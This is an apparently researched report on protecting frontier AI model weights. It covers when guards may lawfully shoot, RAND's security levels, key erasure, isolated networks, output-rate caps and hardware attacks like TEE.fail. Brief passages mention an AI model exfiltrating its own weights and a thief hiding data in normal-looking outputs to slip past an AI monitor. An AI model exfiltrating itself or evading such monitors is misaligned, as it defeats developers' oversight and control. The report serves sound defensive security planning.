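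The police may still find stolen plutonium, so a guard who fails to stop the thief at the fence has not necessarily lost it for good. The number of lives he can expect to save by stopping the thief there is:

lives saved = expected deaths if the thief keeps the property × (1 − chance of recovering it later)

Suppose, for illustration, that a theft of plutonium and a theft of weights would each lead to 1,000 expected deaths if the stolen property were not recovered. If the police have a 60 percent chance of recovering the plutonium, stopping the thief at the fence saves 400 lives on average. If they have only a 5 percent chance of recovering every copy of the weights, stopping that thief before a copy gets out saves 950, more than twice as many.

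The advocate can also point out that the nuclear rules already let an Energy Department guard shoot an unarmed man running away with plutonium, even though he would need expertise, equipment and probably months of work to make a bomb. If the danger of the property in the wrong hands justifies shooting him, it is hard to see why model weights should be exempt just because they are a file.

This argument gives a good reason to take the theft of a very dangerous model more seriously than the theft of oil or gold. But unlike plutonium, a model's capabilities can become easier to get when another developer publishes an equally capable model, so the argument's force depends partly on how long the stolen model stays unusual. If an equally capable model is published a year later, the theft has brought the danger forward by a year. That could still lead to many deaths, but probably fewer than the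 model could cause over its whole existence.

### Harm to a defense mission

A President may designate an asset as vital to national security only if its theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission. The US military now uses AI models in such missions. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) quotes a legal filing about xAI's model Grok by Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley wrote that "Grok’s continued operation and availability is a matter of paramount national security", and that the department had used Grok to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

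He was supporting xAI in a dispute over permits, so he had a reason to stress the model's importance. Even if he was right, his concern was that Grok should keep running. An attacker could stop Grok or make it unreliable by destroying the servers or tampering with the weights, but copying the weights leaves it running exactly as before, and the developer loses only exclusive possession of them.

Sensitive codes, one of the Defense Department's examples, are useful only while they are secret, but model weights still work after they leak.

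Copying could still harm a mission in less direct ways. An enemy with a copy of a targeting model could test it privately until he found inputs that fooled it. He could also use the model himself, and Aschenbrenner fears that even a few months' lead in AI could bring a decisive military advantage. A President could reasonably find that copying a particular military model would jeopardize a defense mission, but he would have to base the finding on what the enemy gained. He would have a much harder time making that finding about every valuable commercial model.

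### Imminence

A thief with a terabyte of weights still needs enough AI chips to hold the model, software to run it, and time to turn its answers into something dangerous. A hostile state might already have the chips and software. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes China stealing a model that can do AI research and using it "immediately" to automate its own AI research. Even then, people would die only after that research had produced a weapon and somebody had used it. Aschenbrenner also concedes that stealing OpenAI's GPT-4 would not help China that much, and his warning concerns much more capable models.

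A terrorist group might have to rent or smuggle chips, which would give the authorities more chances to stop it. Hendrycks and his coauthors want chips that can report their location and that stop working without regular authorization. They accept that such controls would be imperfect.

The delay between the theft and the harm does not by itself defeat the case for force, since the nuclear rules also allow force when the harm would come later. The best reason for the law to require imminence is that someone can usually prevent a distant harm without killing anyone. If a guard were the last person who could prevent the harm, the length of the delay would matter much less.

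Certainty is a bigger obstacle, and the Defense Department's definition of "imminent" depends on it. Stolen plutonium has few uses apart from a weapon or a threat, but a person who steals weights may want to sell them, study them or build a business, as Linwei Ding apparently meant to do with Google's chip secrets. Some thieves would post them online out of principle. The guard would need some reason to think that people would die if this thief or his customers had the copy.

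### Means short of killing

A killing is unnecessary if something milder would achieve the same result, but in practice the milder option often achieves only part of it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka addresses this problem for war in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), where he treats necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. He judges whether a war is proportionate by subtracting its harms from its benefits, then judges whether it is necessary by comparing that result with the result of diplomacy or some other alternative, which may achieve less and carry its own risks.

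The same comparison applies when guards stop a man leaving with a drive. Suppose they could keep the drive inside 98 times in 100 by holding him between two locked doors and searching him, and 99 times in 100 by shooting him. Shooting raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Anyone who defends it has to show that this one point is worth a life, since the guards could have had the other 98 without firing.

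Guards can order a person to stop, surround him, hold him and take the drive. An operator can cut the connection that carries the copy, although he may have to cut more than one. IAPS points out that weights can leave through a data center's main network, the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, or a hidden channel. The weights may also be encrypted so that the thief can't use them.

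Some of these measures must be in place before a theft begins. A guard at a site without them might truthfully say that he had no choice but to shoot, because his employer had never installed the doors or encrypted the drives. That might excuse his decision, but a company should not gain a justification for killing by saving money on security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites for running sensitive models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, and its researchers think that builders could make them today with proven technology. These sites would suit only some uses because their software is fixed and their connections are limited, but a government that considered a model dangerous enough to kill for would have little reason to object to those limits.

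### What the guard can know

Before using deadly force to stop a theft, an Energy Department guard needs good reason to believe that enough nuclear material is present, and he usually has one because of the vault he is guarding. But a guard can't tell by looking at a drive whether it holds a leading model, other files or nothing.

Some secure facilities have zones where staff may not bring any electronic device, even a fitness tracker. A guard who finds a drive in one of these zones knows that someone has broken a rule, but he doesn't know why or what the drive contains.

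Monitoring software might tell him more, but even a good alarm will mostly pick out innocent people if thieves are rare. Imagine a site with 800 employees who each leave once a day, 250 days a year. That makes 200,000 exits. Suppose that one employee a year tries to carry out the weights, that the alarm catches such an attempt 80 percent of the time, and that it wrongly flags one honest exit in 10,000. In an average year the alarm flags 0.8 thieves and 20 honest employees, so the chance that any one of them is a thief is:

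P(thief, given an alarm) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 20) ≈ 4 percent

No sensible guard would shoot on those odds. He would order the person to stop, and the response would give him more evidence. If half of the thieves run and only 2 percent of the honest employees do, an average of 0.4 thieves and 0.4 honest employees a year would trigger an alarm and then run, which raises the chance that a runner is a thief to 50 percent. The honest runner may have misheard the order, panicked or been hiding some smaller offense. If the guards shot everyone who ran after an alarm, they would shoot two innocent employees and two thieves every five years.

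The officers who respond may know even less. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* warns that data centers can look like warehouses, and that dispatchers will send whichever local officers are available. Some of them may not learn why the site matters until they reach the gate. They would be unable to judge how dangerous a particular model was, let alone whether a man in the parking lot was carrying a copy of it.

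Even a guard who is right about what is on the drive needs to know whether another copy has already left, because shooting the thief saves nobody if he has uploaded one. Stopping the last copy is extremely valuable because weights are so easy to duplicate, but that ease also means a guard can seldom tell whether he is looking at the last copy. This weakens the argument from irreversibility at its most important point.

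### Proportionality

Philosophers usually justify defensive killing on grounds of either liability or lesser evil (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Defense*, 2021). A person is liable to defensive harm if he has lost his right against it through his own conduct, as a would-be murderer has. A lesser-evil justification can permit harming someone who keeps all his rights, but only if doing so prevents something much worse.

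The philosopher Jeff McMahan illustrates the difference in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. A victim can save himself either by breaking his attacker's arm or by injuring a bystander less seriously. McMahan thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker has made himself liable to that injury and the bystander hasn't. If the victim could save himself only by killing the bystander, he would need a lesser-evil justification, which requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm caused.

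An employee who knowingly sells a bioweapon model to terrorists is plausibly liable to deadly force if nothing else will stop him, while an honest employee who sets off an alarm is not liable to any force. Others fall in between. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan, 2016) discusses "minimally responsible" threateners, such as people acting under duress, who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being culpable. An employee might copy weights because a foreign government has threatened his family, or because he mistakenly but reasonably believes that the model is harmless. A guard at the gate can't tell these people from a willing spy.

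A rough calculation brings these doubts together. Assume that the shot kills and that the guard has already tried everything milder:

- expected lives saved = chance that the runner has the weights × chance that no other copy has left × extra chance that shooting stops the drive × deaths the copy would cause
- expected innocent deaths = chance that the runner is honest

Suppose that, in addition to the 50 percent from the example above, there is a 50 percent chance that no other copy has left, and that shooting raises the chance of stopping the drive by 10 percentage points over the best alternative. The expected number of lives saved is then 0.025 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1) times the number of deaths the copy would cause. The expected number of innocent deaths is 0.5. The two are equal when the copy would cause 20 deaths on average.

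A copy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to 20,000 deaths would meet that threshold, and some people who worry about AI and pandemics would put the danger much higher. So the risk to innocent employees does not automatically rule out deadly force.

But 20 is only the point at which the expected deaths on each side are equal, and a lesser-evil justification requires much more than equality. If the copy had to threaten ten times as many lives, the threshold would be 200. The break-even point also depends heavily on the alternatives to shooting. If good doors and a search meant that shooting added only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of stopping the drive, the break-even point would rise from 20 deaths to 2,000, even before applying the stricter standard.

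The number of deaths is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody can reliably estimate how many people would die if a particular model were stolen. Someone free to choose the number could justify almost any shooting. The Energy Department made the equivalent judgment for its guards in advance, drawing on decades of weapons physics. Officials could responsibly give guards a similar rule for weights only after testing the model and deciding that its theft threatened many lives, and they would have to reconsider that decision as other models caught up.

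### Four people a guard might face

If a hacker in another country is copying the weights over the network, no guard can reach him. Directive 5210.56 would not settle whether the armed forces may kill him, because it does not cover Department of Defense personnel in military operations under rules of engagement. The copy would almost certainly be finished before anyone found him. Cutting the connection is faster and harms nobody. Hendrycks and his coauthors, who discuss how states might attack each other's AI projects, place the theft of weights well below physical strikes on their scale of escalation.

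Suppose an employee is walking out with a drive. He may be a spy, a frightened man protecting his family, or someone who has forgotten what is in his bag. If he stops, guards can search him. If he runs, the Defense Department's ordinary rule on fleeing suspects will rarely allow them to shoot. The rule requires probable cause to believe that the suspect has committed an offense involving the infliction or threat of serious injury or death, and that his escape would pose an actual or imminent threat of death or serious harm to people in the vicinity. An unarmed employee with a drive has usually threatened nobody, and the people a stolen model might kill would mostly be far away.

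If he reaches his car, the department's personnel may not fire solely to disable a moving vehicle that threatens no one, but they can follow it. Only a special rule for designated weights could justify shooting him, and even then the guards would need strong evidence about the drive, the model and the absence of other copies. They would rarely have that evidence outside an isolated site.

Guards find an unarmed stranger in the server hall, with a device plugged into a machine. They have less doubt about him than about the employee, because he has no right to be there. They also have better alternatives to shooting him, since he is in a closed room, they probably outnumber him, and someone can disconnect the machine. If they arrive within the five minutes that Thiergart and colleagues require for openly stored material, a one-terabyte copy at 10 gigabits per second is less than half finished.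 If they take the 15 minutes allowed under the longer limit, the copy could already be complete, and shooting him would not undo it. If he lunges for a guard's weapon or turns out to have explosives, the guards may need to shoot, but they would then be defending people in the room.

An armed raider is the easiest case, and a guard acting in self-defense need not wait for him to take aim. Under Defense Department guidance, a person may pose an imminent danger if he has a weapon within reach or is running for cover with one. The guard, or a local police officer who has never heard of the site, can make this decision without knowing what is on the servers, whether a copy has left or how many people the model could kill.

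The weights would matter again only if the raider dropped his weapon and ran off with a drive. Because he has threatened people with death, he meets one condition of the Defense Department's rule on fleeing suspects that the employee does not. The guard would still need probable cause to believe that the raider's escape endangered people nearby. A second gun or accomplices waiting outside might well provide it. If the raider was unarmed and alone, the guard would again have to judge what is on the drive.

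## What can armed guards still protect at an AI data center?

Armed guards at an AI data center can still protect the staff, the chips, the power and cooling equipment, and the assurance that nobody has tampered with the hardware, none of which can be copied. They can also delay intruders long enough for an operator to make the stored weights unreadable. They can do all of this under ordinary self-defense law, without special permission to kill someone for copying the weights.

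### Threats that bring someone to the building

Robbers have raided data centers for the equipment alone. RAND cites a facility in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. One server for training or running a leading AI model can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so robbers now have much more reason to try.

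Governments can send soldiers. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND thought foreign forces might one day attack a site that held a strategically important model, as they had already attacked a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. A company's guards could not hold off an army for long. Deterrence is the main protection for a site in a stable country. RAND expected such an attack to require enormous resources and probably provoke serious retaliation. A smaller armed team requires fewer resources, but it needs trained people, and investigators who catch them may be able to find out who sent them.

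Quiet intruders are a more ordinary danger. Attackers who tried to steal hundreds of millions of pounds from the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank posed as overnight janitors and fitted its computers with keyloggers, which record what people type. RAND pointed out that attackers could use any cleaning or repair service with access to the room, and that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk. Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 reported American data breaches involved a physical element, although the compilers of that figure may have defined this differently from RAND.

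Even if encryption keeps an intruder from reading a drive, the intruder may leave something behind that captures the password when an employee next logs in. Guards also rely on computers that an attacker can break into. Activists once gained access to about 150,000 security cameras made by Verkada, and RAND noted that a burglar with that kind of access could find blind spots or switch cameras off during a break-in.

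Guards can stop sabotage more easily than copying. A saboteur has to reach transformers or cooling pumps to wreck them by hand, and the damage is visible. The developer can restore destroyed weights from another site, but it may wait months for replacement chips and electrical equipment. The Department of War's chief AI officer said the military depended on Grok's continued operation. If the military depends on a model in this way, that delay could matter more than the loss of secrecy.

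Attackers can also threaten the staff. RAND cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. Guards at a data center can't protect employees' families at home, so RAND's strictest measures include personal protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive material.

### Hands on the machine

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by using hardware that keeps data encrypted outside the processor and isolated from the rest of the machine, even from the cloud company's administrators. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software are running, which a developer can check before releasing its weights to that machine.

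The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. If it works, an intruder who takes over a server from abroad still can't read the model. More of the remaining danger then comes from people with physical access to the server. RAND also wanted protection against physical attack, but noted that the versions on AI chips lacked it.

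In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail, which breaks these protections on current server processors if the attacker has physical access to the hardware. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted private signing keys from AMD machines even with an additional safeguard switched on. Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips relies on the Intel and AMD protections, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also broke the attestation of Nvidia's chips.

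The reported results were stolen keys and broken attestation, but no stolen model, and there was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Attestation still matters a great deal to a developer that rents computers, because someone who can forge it might cause the developer's software to send weights to an unprotected machine. A security lapse at one building could then lead to a theft over the network somewhere else.

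Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise their products will resist attacks requiring physical access. AMD said it planned no fix. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive. The companies' position is reasonable if someone is guarding the servers, but it leaves the guarding to whoever runs the building. A developer whose model runs in a dozen rented data centers needs good physical security at all of them.

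Thiergart and colleagues made the same point about commercial AI chips in their draft standard of March 2026. They noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep memory isolated and to check what code is running. They want future chips to do both jobs themselves and to resist tampering. But new security features take years to design, so developers would have to ask the manufacturers for them early.

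Until then, the main worry is often a technician, because opening servers is part of his job. A rifle is little use against him unless he becomes violent. A locked rack, an escort who understands the work and an inspection afterwards are more likely to stop him or reveal what he did.

### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask of guards

RAND's 2024 report describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

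| Level | Guards and entry | Searches and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The ordinary guards of a commercial cloud data center | No further measures |
| SL2 | Guarded data centers that admit only authorized people | Staff restrict and log visits |
| SL3 | At least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space | Frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly, and routine sweeps for devices, such as monthly |
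| SL4 | People and digital systems guarding every route at all times | Further approval before any one or two people can get in, and no phones, laptops or drives nearby |
| SL5 | Multiple armed guards at all times | Nobody works alone, and staff inspect equipment often, such as weekly |

RAND recommends armed guards only at SL5, where the attacker might be a state willing to send armed people. It doesn't propose giving the guards any special authority to shoot. Most of the physical security measures it adds between SL2 and SL5 concern who may enter, what they may carry and who watches them. At SL3, it recommends that the developer or a high-end security company handle security, rather than the building's owner, and that testers try to get in.

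These levels are advisory. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They call physical security "the foundation for all other SL5 protections". They would keep weights, and every computer with a network path to them, inside "Red Zones", which are rooms with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless equipment, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Sensors would cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter without an escort.

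The draft's section on facilities and its physical controls do not call for armed guards. They set the response times of 5 and 15 minutes but don't specify who must respond or with what weapons, so a company could apparently meet those provisions with unarmed guards. It could also certify its own rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives as much assurance as government accreditation.

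One of their proposals would limit how much data can leave the most protected computers over a network, and anything larger would have to travel on encrypted physical media. A developer might then move a whole model between sites by truck, which would give guards a new job. They could escort the truck and stop a thief on the road, somewhat as they would with a shipment of plutonium. But if the developer sent the keys separately, robbers who took the truck would have only unreadable files.

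### Buying time to erase the keys

Guards have to keep plutonium out of a thief's hands because nobody can make it harmless in a few seconds. An operator can come close to doing that with encrypted weights by destroying the key.

RAND recommends an encryption strength of at least 256 bits from SL2 upward, and a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes. Overwriting the key takes a small fraction of a second, while overwriting a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes. If no other copy of the key exists, anyone who seizes the drives afterward can't read them.

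A working plan has more steps than that:

1. The developer keeps another copy of the weights at a different site, encrypted with a different key.
2. Sensors or staff raise the alarm, and someone with authority decides that the attack is real.
3. Operators erase the local key everywhere it is stored, including backups.
4. They cut power to the machines running the model, because the weights there may be decrypted inside the chips.

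Model weights are easy to copy, which helps thieves but also lets the owner keep a second copy at another site. If one copy is threatened, the owner can erase its encryption key and carry on from the other. Without a second copy, erasing the key could throw away months of training.

Suppose raiders need 10 minutes to get through the doors to the machines, and operators need two minutes to confirm the alarm and one more to erase the encryption keys and cut the power. The doors alone give the operators more than enough time. If the raiders have explosives and can get through in two minutes, the guards have to delay them for one more minute. They don't have to defeat the raiders or hold out for the 15 minutes the police might take to arrive.

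RAND's measures for SL5 include an "irrecoverable key policy", under which nobody keeps a backup way to access the weights, so if the key is lost, the data is too. This also gives raiders less reason to threaten staff, who can't hand over a key that no longer exists, although raiders might not believe them.

The plan's drawback is that anyone who can trigger the erasure can also shut the site down, including a saboteur who raises a false alarm or a nervous operator. Requiring two people to agree would reduce that risk but take longer, and raiders might capture one of them first. A second control room elsewhere would help if they did. A company that sells access to its model around the clock will be tempted to wait until it is certain of a raid, and by then it may be too late.

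Erasing the key doesn't help if nobody notices the intruder, if a decrypted copy has already left, or if the thief has the key.

### The *Pueblo*, Tehran and Hainan

American crews and diplomats have tried to destroy secrets while an opponent closed in, with mixed results.

North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, a Navy intelligence ship, in January 1968. The crew had about an hour between the first shots and the boarding. They burned papers and smashed equipment with hammers and axes, but they had far too much to destroy, and most of the classified material survived. North Korean fire killed one sailor. The crew never fired the ship's two machine guns. Firing them at the warships and jets around the *Pueblo* would probably have led to more deaths without saving the documents.

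The captured material included cipher machines. The United States could replace the keys, and a machine without current keys should have been of limited use. But around the same time, a Navy communications specialist named John Walker began selling keys to the Soviet Union, which is widely believed to have had access to the captured machines. Destroying or changing a key protects the data only if the enemy has no other copy of the key.

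When Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the Marine guards had orders not to shoot. They used tear gas and fell back while staff behind a steel door shredded documents and wrecked communications equipment. The guards delayed the students, but not long enough for the staff to destroy everything. The Iranians pieced together many of the shredded pages and published them. Shredding had left those pages recoverable, just as deleting a file can leave its data on the drive.

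In April 2001, a Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The 24 crew members began destroying equipment and data in the air and continued for about 15 minutes on the ground. They had little training for this. They attacked equipment with an axe and poured hot coffee into it, but China still obtained some sensitive material.

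All three groups had to destroy many separate objects by hand, and erasing keys is much faster, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to a modern data center. But the crews and diplomats also held more secret material than they could destroy, and lacked the equipment or practice to destroy it quickly. A developer could repeat those mistakes by leaving decrypted copies on research machines or never rehearsing the shutdown. No AI company appears to have publicly reported erasing its keys during a physical attack, so nobody knows how well the method would work under pressure.

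### Data centers on federal land

Some planned AI data centers will stand on land that already has armed federal guards. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants to supply them: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. That October, the Air Force offered developers land on five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. The Army has also looked for companies to build on its land.

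In these projects, private companies generally build and run the data centers under lease. Who guards the building depends on the lease and on where the fence runs. Military police may control the gate of the base while the tenant's guards control the door of the data center. Having to pass both would slow an intruder and give the guards more time to respond, but the tenant's own technicians would have permission to enter.

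A data center's location does not determine when its guards may shoot. Defense Department Directive 5210.56 covers military police but not a tenant's private guards. Military police would still need a presidential designation before they could treat the weights as a vital asset.

No AI data center appears to have received such a designation, at least publicly. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14299, which told the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centers located at its sites, or operated in coordination with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. This is a different designation, with a name taken from the Federal Power Act, and it concerns the protection of a facility's electricity supply. It gives guards no authority to use force, though the similar wording could easily mislead someone writing their orders.

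Guards at Savannah River, which stores plutonium, may shoot as a last resort to stop a thief from taking it. At a data center elsewhere on the site, they could not shoot merely to stop someone from leaving with a drive full of model weights.

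## How should a plan to protect weights use guards and technical controls?

A plan to protect weights should start with technical controls on copying, then use guards against thefts that still require someone inside the building. If the weights are on an isolated network and few copies exist, most thieves have to come in person or recruit someone who works there, and guards can then help.

### Why more guards don't close the other routes

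RAND warned in 2024 that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. Suppose a capable attacker has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights over the network, 20 percent by bribing an employee and 5 percent by breaking in. If the developer doubles its guards and the chance of a successful break-in falls to 1 percent, the attacker still has a 30 percent chance over the network, which he was going to use anyway.

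Several defenses on the same route back each other up. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and expects each layer to hold even if all the others fail. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, a thief gets through all four once in 10,000 attempts. In practice one administrator may control several layers, which makes a successful theft more likely. Only layers on the thief's route count, so a fence and a patrol that would be two layers against a burglar don't help against a hacker.

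### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can make them

At SL3, RAND proposes keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and public use. Making another full copy would require approval from several people, including a senior executive. This protects against the theft of a forgotten backup and gives the security team a short list of machines to watch. It fails if somebody has already made a copy the team doesn't know about, and it helps less with a popular model that has to run in many data centers.

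RAND would also stop even authorized staff from reading the weights directly. They would work through a program that lets them use or adjust the model without giving them the files. The program has to be very restrictive. In RAND's example, someone could copy a whole model with a tool that returns a single weight on request, by running it a trillion times. These limits would make researchers' work harder, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights.

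RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, at most 50 work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

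Two-person authorization reduces the danger from each of these people because a thief would need a second person's approval to act. Thiergart and colleagues would require it for operations on the most sensitive models, with at least one of the two people coming from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A developer can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

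Suppose that each person with access has a 1 percent chance in a given year of being willing to steal the weights, independently of everybody else. For n people:

P(at least one thief) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

P(at least two thieves) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one thief | At least two thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

On these assumptions, a developer that allows 100 people to act alone is more likely than not to have a thief among them. With 20 people and a two-person rule, the chance of having two thieves who could approve each other's requests is about 2 percent. The actual risk is greater, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee will look for a second. An honest colleague may also approve a request without reading it, or hand over a password, as Edward Snowden's colleagues did.

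At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that several people have time to notice a malicious change. The delay would also slow an engineer trying to repair a broken service.

### Encryption with keys in hardware

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive, and it helps most if the key never leaves a protected part of the chip. For SL4, RAND proposes generating the key there and letting the chip run only code that auditors have checked and signed. This code could decrypt the weights and use them to answer questions, but could not output them or the key. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to have its own key store that the rest of the server can't read.

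An attacker may still get the weights out through a long sequence of permitted operations, even though each one might reveal almost nothing. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger blocks of code that engineers have already tested for such leaks. Either approach makes it harder for researchers to try something new. The TEE.fail attack showed that hardware protection can also fail against someone with physical access to the server, so it still depends on guards and locked racks.

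Many organizations find confidential computing hard to use. VentureBeat reports that 84 percent of respondents to a survey had trouble validating attestation and that a lack of skills hampered 75 percent. AI companies have an additional reason to adopt it, because the same hardware can protect both model weights and customers' data. A paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both uses.

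### Isolated networks

An isolated network blocks hackers in other countries and employees who try to upload files from their desks. It also blocks an AI model that tries to send out its own weights, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a kind of insider threat.

Cutting a model off from all outside connections is a heavy burden. The developer can't sell access to the model, and staff have to travel to a secure site to work on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about protecting research ideas, expect that keeping out the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

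Isolation usually fails because people have to move files in and out, as happened with Wen Ho Lee's relabeled files. A careless technician can also connect a cable that should have stayed unplugged. To catch such mistakes, RAND suggests running software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address. If it succeeds, the staff know that the isolation has failed.

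### Removable media and exit searches

Once the network is closed, a thief has to carry the weights out. The developer can make this harder by removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and by banning phones, laptops and drives from the area. At SL5, RAND would let data leave an isolated network only rarely, after several people had reviewed it, and on encrypted media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. It suggests optical discs.

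For a one-terabyte model, that means discs of 10 gigabytes or less. A thief who compressed the model to half a terabyte would still need 50 of them. The earlier example of an exit search gave guards a 0.2 chance of finding a drive. If the thief took five discs at a time, he would have to pass the search ten times:

P(caught at least once) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Guards who search no better than before get ten chances to catch the thief instead of one. This advantage disappears if the thief can smuggle in his own large drive and find a working port, so guards also need to search people on the way in.

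At the imaginary site with 800 employees and 200,000 exits a year, a two-minute search at each exit would take about 6,700 hours of guards' time annually and as much of the employees' time. Staff would also have to put up with being treated as suspects, which might make them less willing to report a worrying colleague. Losing those reports would be serious. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

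### Capping the flow of data

An output-rate limit lets the protected computers stay connected but restricts how much data they can send. RAND suggests enforcing it in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside the protected area then can't raise the limit.

The calculation is the same as for copying time, except that the developer chooses the time and works out the speed. For a one-terabyte model to take a year to leave:

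cap = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 32 kilobytes per second

A model produces text in short pieces called tokens. At four bytes per token, 32 kilobytes per second allows 8,000 tokens per second, enough for about 160 people to use the model at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. That might suit a research site, but a large public service needs far more. A service sending a million tokens per second transmits 4 megabytes per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in less than three days.

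But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with four bits per weight, which would halve the size of a model stored at one byte per weight. Many large models also consist of specialized parts, and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from perhaps a quarter of the weights. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size. The table applies this advice to a one-terabyte model.

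| Limit on output | Speed | Full 1 terabyte | Four-bit version, 500 gigabytes | RAND's tenfold discount, 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a year | 32 kB/s | 1 year | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the weights a year | 1.6 kB/s | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL5 limit for an isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month | 19 kB/s | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
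| Public service with no cap, a million tokens a second | 4 MB/s | 3 days | 35 hours | 7 hours |

RAND's SL5 limit looks looser than its SL4 limit because it is a fixed amount, while the SL4 limit depends on the model's size. The SL5 limit also covers discs and drives, and a developer at SL5 would still have to keep the SL4 limit on its network connections. But the table shows why 50 gigabytes a month would be too generous on its own for a one-terabyte model.

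The cap also has to apply to all accounts combined. In one of its SL3 examples, RAND gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and suggests allowing perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take a 500-gigabyte copy, but an attacker who broke into all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. For SL3, RAND also suggests a total limit of 1 percent of the weights per year, which would prevent this.

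A cap on a network, like a vault door for plutonium, gives defenders time after a theft has begun. If the security team has a 2 percent chance each day of noticing a transfer, its chance of noticing is only about 6 percent over three days but more than 99.9 percent over a year. These figures assume that each day's chance is independent of the others. Extra days help much less if the thief has found a method that the team's software can't detect.

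### Why RAND's experts disagreed about caps

RAND describes a "heated debate" over rate limits. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and thought developers could adopt them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm.

Both groups could be right about different systems. A cap of a few kilobytes per second is a strong defense for a research site whose staff need only short answers and summary results. The same cap would shut down a public service, and one high enough for that service would let someone copy the weights out within days. RAND itself warns that rate limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, because their weights would be closer in size to ordinary traffic.

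The three-day figure for a public service is a worst case. It assumes that the thief has taken over the servers and replaced every answer with stolen data, which customers would notice at once. A careful thief would hide the data inside answers that looked normal. If hidden data made up 1 percent of the output, the full terabyte would take about nine and a half months, and the 100-gigabyte version would take a month.

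A developer with a public service therefore needs to inspect the content of outgoing data as well as the amount. RAND's suggestions include automatic alerts for large amounts of unreadable output, a second AI model that looks for suspicious answers, and small random changes to the output, which might scramble hidden data. RAND considers these defenses less reliable than most of its other measures because the field is so new. The developer could also rerun a sample of requests on a trusted machine and compare the answers. Small numerical differences between chips would still leave a thief some room to hide data, but much less than without the check.

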